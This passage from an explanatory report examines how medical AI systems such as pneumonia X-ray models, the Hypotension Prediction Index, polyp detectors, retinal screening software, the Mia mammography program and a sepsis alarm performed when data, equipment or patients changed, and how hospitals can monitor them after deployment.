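Two earlier studies of chest X-rays give examples of such cues. In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a pneumonia-detection model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

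A rule that diagnoses pneumonia in every Mount Sinai patient and no one else has an AUC of about 0.86, without using any information about the lungs. Mount Sinai supplied just over nine tenths of the pneumonia cases and about a fifth of the other X-rays, so the rule has a sensitivity of about 92% and a specificity of about 80%. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of the two. Zech and colleagues also showed that a model could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly from the images, so the pneumonia model could have relied on this shortcut, though this does not prove that it did.

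In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied models that detect COVID-19 in medical images. Developers had often taken the images of infected and uninfected patients from different collections. The models did almost perfectly on new images from those collections but much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers traced which parts of an image affected the score and found that the models relied partly on text markers at the edges and on the position of the patient's shoulders.

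In 2024, Yang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that models reading medical images used signs of a patient's race, sex and age as shortcuts, and that corrections that made a model fair on its original data often failed on data from elsewhere. A specialist checking the images by eye may not notice what a model is using, because some of the cues are as faint as those in Mouton and colleagues' tissue images.

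### An alarm for low blood pressure

None of these X-ray models had been through an outcome trial, but the Hypotension Prediction Index has been through many. The American company Edwards Lifesciences developed this software for use during surgery and sold it with its monitors until 2024, when BD bought that part of the business. Anaesthetists watch a patient's mean arterial pressure, which is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. In this research, hypotension means a mean pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute. Patients who have more hypotension during surgery also tend to have more kidney and heart injuries afterwards.

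The index, which Hatib and colleagues published in 2018, is a number from 0 to 100 that should rise before blood pressure falls. They started with 3,022 features of the arterial pressure wave and more than 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23 in a formula that gives the probability of hypotension 5, 10 or 15 minutes later. On patients outside the training data, the formula had an AUC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead.

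Wijnberge and colleagues published the first randomised trial in *JAMA* in 2020. According to its protocol, *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*, staff would connect the monitor to 60 patients at one hospital but cover it completely in the control group. Doctors in the other group used the index to guide treatment. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* reports that median time in hypotension was 8.0 minutes with the index and 32.7 minutes without it.

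In the same year, Maheshwari and colleagues ran a larger trial with 214 patients and found no difference in the amount of hypotension. *Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy*, which reports a later, favourable trial in chest surgery, notes that patients in the Maheshwari trial did have less hypotension with the index if one counts only the episodes in which doctors acted on the alarm. An alarm cannot help a patient if the doctor ignores it, so low compliance may well have weakened the effect. But counting only those episodes loses the protection of randomisation, because doctors may have acted mainly in the cases that were easiest to treat.

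Most later trials were small and favourable. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* pooled 12 studies with 1,149 patients and found that hypotension was shorter when the index was used. It also found statistical signs that studies with disappointing results had not been published. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial with 99 patients, the index group had less hypotension but more high blood pressure, so some of the treatment may have been unnecessary.

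### How the training data gave away the answer

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, questioned accuracy results from 2018 in which the index, at one threshold, caught more than 60% of hypotensive events with practically no false alarms. They doubted that anyone could predict hypotension with such certainty, and looked for an explanation in how the developers had chosen their data.

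For the positive examples, the developers took the reading from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before each hypotensive event, when the patient's pressure could have been at any level. For the negative examples, they took the reading from the middle of 30-minute stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotensive event. The pressure in a negative example was therefore always above 75. Neither set included patients whose pressure dipped to 70 and recovered, or stayed at 70 for an hour without falling further.

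In the data that remained, a pressure below 75 was always followed by hypotension. Some invented numbers show what this does to a rule that looks only at the current pressure and sounds an alarm below 75. Suppose there are 1,000 readings:

| Current pressure | Hypotension follows | No hypotension follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75 mmHg | 70 | 270 |
| 75 mmHg or above | 30 | 630 |

On all 1,000 readings, the rule has a sensitivity of 70% (70 of 100), a specificity of 70% (630 of 900) and an AUC of 0.70. Only 70 of its 340 alarms are correct. The developers' selection would remove all 270 false alarms. It would also remove some of the 630 readings in the bottom row, but the rule gets all of those right. Sensitivity would stay at 70%, specificity would rise to 100%, the AUC would rise to 0.85 and every alarm would be correct, although the rule would be the same.

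Enevoldsen and Vistisen did this with simulated pressures and got an accuracy curve with the same odd shape as the published one. They presented their explanation as a hypothesis because the company kept the formula secret. If they were right, the selection affected the index itself as well as its test scores. In the training data, the current pressure predicted the outcome perfectly when it was below 75 mmHg, so using any other feature could only make the prediction worse. Training would therefore have pushed the index towards repeating the current pressure, which the monitor already showed.

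The validation studies available in 2022 could not settle the matter. Six of the eight used the same selection or produced a similarly lopsided curve. One by Ranucci and colleagues avoided the bias and found an AUC of only 0.768, but it included just 77 hypotensive events. Only one study compared the index with the current pressure, and it found a higher AUC for the index (0.926) than for the pressure (0.807). Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, reported that an erratum had since retracted the main conclusion of one validation study. They wanted the company to retest or rebuild the index and show that it beat a free pressure alarm set between 70 and 75 mmHg.

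### The index against the number on the monitor

In *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024) compared the index with current blood pressure in 100 patients. For predicting hypotension within five minutes, the AUC was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for current pressure. Hypotension followed 31.9% of the index's standard alarms, which sound above 85, and 32.9% of alarms set at a pressure of 72 mmHg. In the selected data, hypotension had followed every reading that low.

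Mulder and colleagues also found that an alarm at 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time. That figure includes the time when both alarms were silent, so it can overstate how closely their warnings match. If each sounded for 10% of an operation and they disagreed for 3% of it, then about 15% of the time that one alarm was sounding, the other would be silent. The nearly equal AUCs and shares of correct alarms are better evidence that the index adds little.

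Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) replied with much more data in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, which analysed more than four million readings from 2,022 patients. Five of the 14 authors worked for the manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences. The researchers repeated the original analysis, which works backwards from events, and then ran a forward analysis, which takes each reading and checks whether hypotension follows. The forward analysis included readings between 65 and 75 mmHg, but its main version left out periods in which a sudden rise in pressure suggested that someone had treated the patient.

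| Minutes ahead | Index, original method (AUC) | Index, forward method (AUC) | Current pressure, forward method (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues concluded that the index is highly useful for predicting hypotension. Their figures support this and show that its accuracy did not come only from the biased selection. But the current pressure predicted hypotension at least as well at all three intervals, and it accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. The index is therefore not an exact copy of the pressure, but whatever else it contains did not raise its AUC above that of the pressure.

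Another defence is that hypotension is too narrow a target. Longrois and de Tymowski (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is clinically relevant*, contrasted a physiological approach with what they called a purely computational debate. In a separate analysis of 1,683 surgical patients, Davies and colleagues counted an alert as correct if any of several signs of unstable circulation, such as low blood flow from the heart, followed within 15 minutes. With invasive monitoring, 94.6% of alerts above 85 met this standard. But so did 91.4% of alerts at the much lower threshold of 50, which suggests that instability by this definition is very common. To judge whether the alerts are informative, we would need to know how often instability occurs without an alert, and whether current blood pressure predicts it equally well.

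### Did less hypotension protect the kidneys?

Hypotension is a surrogate endpoint. Doctors try to prevent it in the hope of preventing injury, but the early trials were too small to measure injury reliably. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that analysed 917 patients in 28 hospitals, 27 in Spain and one in Jordan. The primary endpoint was moderate or severe kidney injury within seven days. Edwards Lifesciences had no part in the trial, though it had paid several of the investigators for other work.

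Kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients with the index and 7.0% with standard care, a risk ratio of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). Complications of any kind were about equally common, at 31.9% and 29.7%, and five patients died in the index group and four in the standard-care group. But doctors treated the two groups differently, giving drugs that raise blood pressure to 89.1% of patients with the index and 76.9% with standard care.

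The trial does not rule out a real benefit or harm. Its planners expected a 10% rate of kidney injury with standard care and wanted to detect a halving. At the actual rate of 7.0%, detecting a halving with 80% power takes about 630 patients per arm, but the trial had only about 459. Detecting a fall from 7.0% to 6.1% would take nearly 12,000 per arm. The researchers also did not record blood pressure during surgery, so nobody can tell whether the index reduced hypotension in these patients.

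The wider evidence is similar. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients. Patients whose care was guided by the index spent about 20 minutes less in hypotension, but there was no clear difference in kidney injury, complications or deaths. The hypotension results also carry a high risk of bias, because doctors knew which patients had the index and could have been more attentive to them. Edwards Lifesciences sponsored a trial that might have added to this evidence, the *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial*, but the registry entry lists it as terminated, with 407 patients enrolled.

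*Beyond the numbers* (Passos, Melo and colleagues, 2026) offers several reasons why preventing hypotension might not protect the kidneys. Low blood pressure may be a sign of a frail patient or a difficult operation rather than the cause of the injury. The drugs that raise pressure may also change blood flow within the kidney, which could offset some of the benefit. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues suggest that doctors may need to tailor the response to each patient instead of following one protocol. Any of these explanations could be right, and all would apply equally to a simple pressure alarm.

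### What the first trial could not separate

Let U be the average time in hypotension under usual care, A the average with a simple pressure alarm and H the average with the index. Then

U − H = (U − A) + (A − H)

Wijnberge and colleagues estimated U − H, the total benefit of using the index instead of usual care. The part due to the algorithm is A − H. The trial had no group with a simple early alarm, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the algorithm. A − H could be zero, with the whole benefit coming from prompting doctors to act early. Enevoldsen and Vistisen made this point about the trials in 2022, suggesting that an ordinary alarm at 75 mmHg might achieve the same benefit.

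The problem is especially clear in *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, a 2024 trial with 60 patients. Doctors treated the control group only when blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg, by which time hypotension was already starting. In the other group, they could act once the index passed 85, which Mulder's results suggest usually happens at a pressure of about 73 mmHg. The trial therefore compared early treatment with late treatment, and patients treated early could have done better even if the index were only the pressure reading on a different scale.

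Drug trials avoid this by giving the control group a placebo, so doctors can attribute a good result for acetaminophen to the drug itself. The equivalent control for the index is an alarm that uses only the current pressure but sounds about as often and leads to the same treatment.

*Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, a protocol published by Mulder, Florax and colleagues in 2026, describes a trial built this way. The trial assigns 142 patients at one Dutch hospital to either an alarm that sounds when the index exceeds 85 or one that sounds when mean arterial pressure drops below 72 mmHg. Staff cover part of the screen so that the treating doctors don't know which alarm they are hearing. The primary endpoint combines how long and how far the pressure falls below 65 mmHg, and the trial aims to show that the pressure alarm is not much worse than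 the index alarm.

This design estimates A − H directly. But if the two alarms perform equally well, the trial would need a third group with usual care to show whether both are useful or neither is. It is also far too small to compare rates of kidney injury.

Researchers can learn a lot about which cues a model uses without running another trial. They can compare the model with the simplest available rule on the same readings, as Mulder and Davies did. They can also hold the suspected cue constant, for example by taking only the moments when a patient's pressure was exactly 72 mmHg and checking whether hypotension followed more often when the index was higher. If it did not, the index would add nothing at that pressure. With a chest X-ray model, they can cover the tag in the corner, or paste it onto images from another hospital, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

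### When it matters what the model uses

A hospital that has not yet bought the index needs to know A − H, because the alternative is a free alarm. If the index is no better than that alarm, the hospital could spend the money on something else. A hospital that already has the index, and whose patients have less hypotension as a result, has less reason to care about A − H. Its doctors might watch for overtreatment, since about two thirds of the alarms in Mulder's study were false, but a simple alarm at 72 mmHg would give false alarms about as often.

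Knowing what a model uses matters more when the model moves to a new hospital. A patient at 70 mmHg is close to 65 in any operating theatre, so current blood pressure is not strictly a shortcut. An index that mostly follows it should work about as well elsewhere, provided the sensor is accurate. A hospital's tag has no such stable link to pneumonia, so a model that relies on it could fail at the first hospital with different tags, even after an excellent trial. A buyer who can afford only one extra test before such a move would spend much less on testing the model with the tag covered than on repeating the trial.

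The larger uncertainty about the index, though, is whether preventing hypotension helps patients. If it doesn't, neither alarm is worth acting on, and testing what the algorithm has learned could not show that.

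## Medical AI that did worse when clinics, equipment or patients changed

A blood pressure reading means much the same in any operating theatre, but most medical AI systems depend on things that vary more, such as cameras, scanner software and doctors' habits. In five well-documented cases, one of these things changed and the system then did worse, or seemed to, than its earlier results had suggested. Such a case doesn't count against relying on outcome trials unless the system had passed one, so we need to know what evidence each system had before the change.

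### Polyp detection outside the trials

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any polyps. The main targets are adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. AI systems are designed to raise this rate by drawing a box around suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

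These systems had strong evidence behind them. In 21 randomised trials with more than 18,000 patients, doctors found adenomas in 44.0% of patients with AI and 35.9% without it. The pooled estimate of the relative increase was about 24%. But the detection rate is a surrogate endpoint, and the trials found no significant increase in the detection of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer.

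*Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) reports on the use of Medtronic's GI Genius, a polyp-detection system, at Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit for three months in 2022. Doctors received the standard training and no further encouragement. They used the system in 97% of eligible colonoscopies, but their detection rate was 40.1%, compared with 41.8% before.

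The researchers also compared the change in detection at the AI site with the change over the same period at five other Stanford units that had no AI. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once. It gave an odds ratio of 1.14 in favour of the AI (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). Detection fell at the AI site, but the ratio is above 1 because detection fell further at the other units after adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination.

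Other studies of routine practice also seemed disappointing. Patel and colleagues pooled eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients, and MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice* described the result as a failure to improve detection. A third of the eight studies favoured ordinary colonoscopy, while none of the trials in an earlier pooled analysis had.

#### A random roll-out

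In late 2022 the US Veterans Health Administration bought more than 100 GI Genius computer-aided detection devices. It could not afford enough for all its hospitals, so it chose at random which ones would get them, according to MedPath. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 facilities that received devices with 97 that did not, using records of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they did not. The difference between the two changes is 4.9 percentage points, and the adjusted odds ratio was 1.22 (1.15 to 1.28).

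When all the results are on the same scale, the VA result does not appear to contradict the earlier studies. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled seven randomised trials of the device that both Stanford and the VA used, and found a smaller gain than the 24% for all devices. The figures for Stanford and the VA below are approximate conversions from odds ratios.

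| Evidence | Relative change in detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seven randomised trials of GI Genius | +12% | +3% to +22% |
| Eight non-randomised studies | +11% | −3% to +28% |
| Stanford | +8% | −11% to +26% |
| VA roll-out | +10% | +7% to +12% |

All four estimates lie between 8% and 12%. The second and third are not statistically significant because their intervals are wide. The Stanford study would have needed roughly 3,200 colonoscopies in each of its four groups (sites with and without AI, before and after) to detect a gain of 4.9 points with 80% power. Its groups had between 538 and 619. So there is little sign that GI Genius lost its benefit outside the trials.

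#### Other explanations

Part of the gap between 12% for GI Genius and 24% for all devices is arithmetic, because a doctor who already finds adenomas in half of all patients has less room for a relative increase than one who finds them in a third. But a gap remains in the odds ratios, which partly allow for this. The overall trial results correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.40, against the VA's 1.22. The devices may also differ in quality.

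Some trials may also have exaggerated the benefit. In *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024) note that the doctors in the trials knew when they were using AI, were often experienced, and often co-wrote the published results. They may have inspected the bowel more carefully when they had the AI. However, randomised trials do not always favour the AI. In one at seven hospitals in six countries, doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with a system made by Pentax and 37.7% without it. With 497 patients, that trial was also too small to rule out a gain like the VA's.

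Distrust of the AI does not explain the Stanford result. Watkins and colleagues surveyed the 24 Stanford doctors, and 22 replied. More than four fifths of those 22 were enthusiastic about AI in endoscopy both before and after trying it, and 62% of respondents said the result had surprised them. Interviews with 11 of the doctors produced no single explanation for it.

Doctors may also have become less careful because they relied on the AI. The software can only mark a polyp that the camera shows, so a doctor who looks behind fewer folds of the bowel wall can miss more adenomas than the software helps find. Ladabaum and colleagues considered this the most worrying explanation. Doctors do most of their searching while withdrawing the camera, and the time they spent on this at the VA did not change measurably. This is some evidence against the explanation, but doctors can search less carefully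 in the same amount of time.

The VA data suggest that Stanford's doctors weren't simply too good already to benefit. VA doctors started with a higher average adenoma detection rate than Stanford's, and even those who started above 65% improved, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Of the doctors who started below 40%, 55% reached that level after their hospital got the device, compared with 20% at hospitals without it.

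Chance therefore explains most of the apparent failure at Stanford. Ladabaum and colleagues warned against dismissing their study as an outlier. That was reasonable in 2023, when another hospital had just reported lower detection with AI, but a randomised comparison with about 140 times as many procedures now deserves much more weight.

The VA study doesn't settle whether the device improves patients' health. It found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected, and it had no data on polyp size or later cancer. It also measured the effect of making the device available, without recording when doctors switched it on. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes a separate analysis of US health records, in which the rate of cancers between examinations was nearly half as high with AI. But the comparison was with earlier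 practice, so other improvements could account for the difference. A large randomised trial in Europe should provide better evidence, as it will follow patients for bowel cancer and deaths (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). The VA decided to buy devices for all its facilities without waiting for that trial.

### Retinal photographs that the software could not use

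Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease reached clinics in Thailand without having been tested in a patient-outcome trial. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reported that it had done well in a retrospective test on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough for a person to grade.

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a result that a deep learning system could in principle give in less than ten minutes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics to find out how the system worked in practice.

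The main problem was that the system often gave no result. Its designers had set it to reject any photograph below a certain quality, and it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs it received, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. When the system rejected a photograph, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to send each image over the internet, and one nurse said slow connections had limited her clinic to 10 patients in the first two hours of the day.

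The clinic's results therefore depended on two quantities:

P(correct result) = P(image accepted) × P(correct result, given an accepted image)

A test on gradable images measures a system's accuracy on the images it accepts, but not the share it accepts. If a system accepts 79% of images and is right on 95% of those, it gives a correct result for 75% of all images. Accuracy on accepted images seems to have stayed high in Thailand. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later prospective study of 7,651 Thai patients, found 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease, with local specialists checking every image.

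An outcome trial in these clinics would have been a good way to find this problem, because it would have counted patients who never reached the second clinic along with everyone else. Laboratory tests missed the problem because they left out the photographs that caused it.

#### Seven commercial systems

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven commercial systems on retinal photographs of 23,724 US veterans, taken in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. Each system already had regulatory approval or was in clinical use. The published evidence for them was mainly accuracy studies, many of which had excluded poor photographs. The companies knew in advance which camera the VA used and which patients it referred, so they could adjust their software.

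Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84% when measured against the VA's original grades. The researchers invited 23 companies, but only five took part, and the researchers agreed not to reveal which results belonged to which company.

A sensitivity of 51% sounds as if the system missed half of the eye disease, but the VA refers patients with even mild disease, and also those whose photographs are unreadable. This makes a large difference to what the systems had to flag:

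| Reason the VA would refer the patient | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable photographs | 3,861 | 46% |
| Mild disease | 3,321 | 39% |
| Moderate or worse disease | 1,283 | 15% |

A system could therefore have low sensitivity mainly because it treated unreadable photographs or mild disease differently from the VA. When specialists regraded a sample of 735 visits, three of the seven systems matched the VA's graders at detecting moderate or worse disease. But the VA's broad referral rule can't explain why one system missed about a quarter of the cases at the most advanced stage, when the VA's graders missed none.

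The systems did better in Atlanta than in Seattle. Staff in Atlanta gave every patient drops to widen the pupils, and 2.5% of visits there produced unreadable photographs, compared with 16.2% in Seattle, where staff did not use drops routinely. The drops plausibly explain much of the gap, but Atlanta also trained its technicians more thoroughly and had them retake poor photographs, and the two cities' patients differed in ethnicity.

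Disease was about equally common in both cities, at 14% in Seattle and 12% in the other, when the unreadable photographs are excluded. Lee and colleagues also suggest that it was twice as common in Seattle, at 30% against 15%, which would affect how many of the alarms were correct, but those percentages include the unreadable photographs.

More recent results are better. In the London study by Rudnicka and colleagues, which included three of the five companies from the American study, eight systems detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of the cases that needed referral. But the test was also easier, because the English programme widens every patient's pupils and does not refer patients for mild disease alone. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better software. The share of patients with no visible disease who were flagged still varied widely between systems, from 4.3%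 to 61.4%.

### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The clearest example of a change in equipment comes from breast screening in north-east Scotland. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 mammograms that the screening service had taken between 2016 and 2019. Mia had European approval and had been tested retrospectively, and Kheiron had trained and tested it on images from four manufacturers' machines. But nobody had evaluated it on the model of machine that Aberdeen used, although it had processed images from an older model by the same maker.

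Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and the company's preset threshold was 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test set, compared with the 5.0% the service actually recalled. The researchers ran Mia on old images, and nobody acted on its scores.

The researchers then gave the company local images with known results so that it could choose a new threshold. The monthly recall rate at the new threshold was between 8.3% and 13.2% at first. It jumped to between 23.8% and 38.6% when engineers upgraded the software on the mammography machines from version 1.7 to 1.8, even though the AI itself had not changed.

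We can be fairly confident that the upgrade caused the rise in the AI's recall rate. Engineers upgraded four machines at different times, and the rate rose on each machine after its own upgrade. A change in the women attending would have affected all four machines at the same time. The first human reader's recall rate and accuracy hardly changed.

#### How a shift in scores multiplies recalls

Let S be a woman's score and t the threshold, so that the recall rate is P(S > t). If new equipment adds an amount d to every score, the recall rate becomes

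P(S + d > t) = P(S > t − d)

The effect is the same as lowering the threshold by d. Most women have no cancer and score below the threshold, so a modest shift can push many of them over it.

Suppose the scores of women without cancer follow a bell curve, and the threshold flags the top 10% of them. Suppose the scores of women with cancer follow the same curve, centred 2.3 standard deviations higher. If an upgrade then raises every score by three quarters of a standard deviation, these are the results:

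| | Before the upgrade | After it, same threshold | After it, threshold raised to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer flagged | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Women with cancer flagged | 85% | 96% | 85% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

False alarms triple, but the AUC does not change, because every woman's score has moved by the same amount and the AUC depends only on how the system ranks them. Mia's AUC in Aberdeen was also 0.95. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would have had no warning that Mia would recall nearly half of all women.

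The same reasoning explains why a new threshold can correct the problem. The company ended up using one threshold, 0.2712, for images from before the upgrade and another, 0.4319, for images from after it. Together they reduced the recall rate in the test set to 13.0%. Sensitivity for cancers the service had found at screening fell from 98.3% to 91.4%, which was still above the first reader's 86.1%. A 13.0% recall rate is too high for a program working alone, but in Britain a second reader and arbitration would remove many of the false alarms.

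To recalibrate the AI, the company needed 16,204 screens, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer. Too few of these cancers were from after the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply another 35. Many clinics would struggle to collect this much data, and they would need to do it again after the next upgrade. A randomised trial would not have avoided the problem, because even a trial as large as MASAI used only one make of machine.

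### A sepsis alarm in a pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals use software to warn staff of it early. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a company that sells patient-record software, because the model was producing too many false alarms. No outcome trial of the model had been published at the time, so this case can't show that a trial result failed to last.

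Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame the change in patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of the letter's writers chaired the committee that made the decision. The letter gives no alarm rates, but invented numbers can show how such a change works. Suppose an alarm sounds for every patient with a fever:

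| | Before the pandemic | During it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with bacterial sepsis | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, with fever | 40 | 40 |
| Other patients | 950 | 950 |
| Of these, with fever | 95 | 380 |
| Alarms | 135 | 420 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 30% | 10% |

The alarm still catches 40 of the 50 cases, so its sensitivity is unchanged at 80%. But staff now get three times as many alarms, and nine in ten are false.

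Raising the threshold helped in Aberdeen because women with cancer still mostly scored higher than the others after the mammography upgrade shifted the scores. It would not help with this alarm, which cannot distinguish a fever caused by COVID-19 from one caused by bacterial sepsis. Any threshold high enough to prevent alerts for the first would also prevent alerts for the second. The developer would have to add information that separates the two, such as a virus test, and retrain the model. Switching the alarm off until then was a reasonable choice.

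### What can change, and how

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues sort the causes of distribution shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Changes in technology include new scanners and less visible changes, such as a software update that alters how patient records define a measurement the model uses. The population can change when a city hospital takes over rural clinics, or when a new treatment lowers patients' risk. For example, a model that predicts heart disease may overestimate the risk once most patients take statins. Behaviour can change when a celebrity's diagnosis prompts worried people with few symptoms to seek care, or when insurers start to pay more for one diagnosis than another.

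Statisticians classify shifts by what happens to the probabilities. Let x be the system's input and y the correct answer. The chance of seeing a given pair is

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the chance of the answer given the input. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use the usual names. In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not, as when a clinic starts to see older patients whose images mean the same as before. In concept drift, p(y | x) changes, as when a fever becomes weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before.

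Real cases often mix these kinds of shift. Dolin and colleagues count changes in data collection as covariate shift, which would include Aberdeen's upgrade. But after the upgrade, a Mia score of 0.3 also meant a lower chance of cancer than before, so the relationship between the score and cancer had changed.

### Monitoring after deployment

Hospitals can detect some of these changes without knowing which patients are ill. They can count the images a system rejects and the patients it flags, then compare the counts with those from earlier weeks. By the sample-size formula used for trials, detecting a rise in the recall rate from 10% to 30% takes only about 60 mammograms from before the change and 60 from after. A busy machine in Aberdeen took that many in about a week.

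But the recall rate barely changes when an AI system starts missing cancers. Fewer than 1% of the women screened in Aberdeen had a cancer that the service found. If Mia had stopped flagging half of those cancers, its recall rate would have fallen from 13.0% to about 12.7%, a drop too small to notice among normal monthly variation. Images can also change in ways that do no harm, so if an alarm shows that they have changed, staff should check the system's accuracy before switching it off.

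#### Waiting for outcomes

Checking accuracy requires the correct answers, which may arrive late. The time needed to detect a drop is roughly

T = n/λ + D

where n is the number of cases needed, λ is the number that occur each year and D is the delay before the last of them comes to light.

Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 200 cancers from after the change and a similar number from before. Aberdeen's data contained 606 cancers over three years, including 156 interval cancers, so 200 would occur in about a year. Some of those would not be found until the next screening round three years later, so the service would need about four years to be sure of the drop. Of the 200 cancers, the AI would miss about 20 because of the drop, though other readers would catch some of them. For a smaller hospital, or for a subgroup with a tenth of the patients, collecting 200 cancers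 would take ten years or more.

Sepsis usually becomes apparent within days, so hospitals can soon check whether a sepsis alarm was correct. But staff who respond to a correct alarm may prevent the sepsis, and the alarm is then recorded as false. Retraining the model on those records could make it miss patients like those its alarms had helped.

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to treat monitoring as a formal test. Let M₀ be the system's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that the hospital will accept. The hospital then tests

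H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

It has to choose τ in advance so that it can't explain away a drop afterwards. It also has to allow for repeated testing, because an ordinary test run every day at the 5% level will give about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing has changed. Methods designed for continuous checking limit false alarms, for example by adding up small deviations and raising an alarm only when the total passes a limit.

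Hospitals can shorten the wait by asking specialists to label a few well-chosen cases, such as those where the system is least certain. This works for retinal photographs because a specialist can see the disease in the image. It works less well for mammograms, since some interval cancers leave no visible trace on the earlier image. Dolin and colleagues accept that the shortage of labels is still unsolved.

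Few companies seem to plan for these changes. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The first warning often comes from doctors and nurses. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues advise hospitals to give staff an easy way to report when a system's output stops making sense, and to have a committee that can act on the reports. Before a system goes live in a new place, they suggest running it with its output hidden from doctors, so that staff can check it on local patients without risk. In Aberdeen, a few days of this would have shown that the preset threshold was far too low.

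#### When the AI itself changes

A new version of the AI is easier to check than a new scanner, because a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. The comparison then depends only on the cases where the two versions disagree. In Larsen and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Transpara, for example, 23 of the 200 interval cancers rose to the highest score and 24 dropped below it. The net change of −1 has a standard error of about 7 (√47), so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from 14 fewer to 12 more of these cancers at the highest score.

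Even a test with more than 100,000 women has a margin of error of about seven percentage points for the cancers that matter most to an outcome trial. The test is still much cheaper than a second trial, and doctors can look at the 47 images to see whether the new version tends to miss a particular kind of tumour. A hospital should also reset the threshold if the new scores are higher or lower overall, and repeat the comparison within important subgroups.

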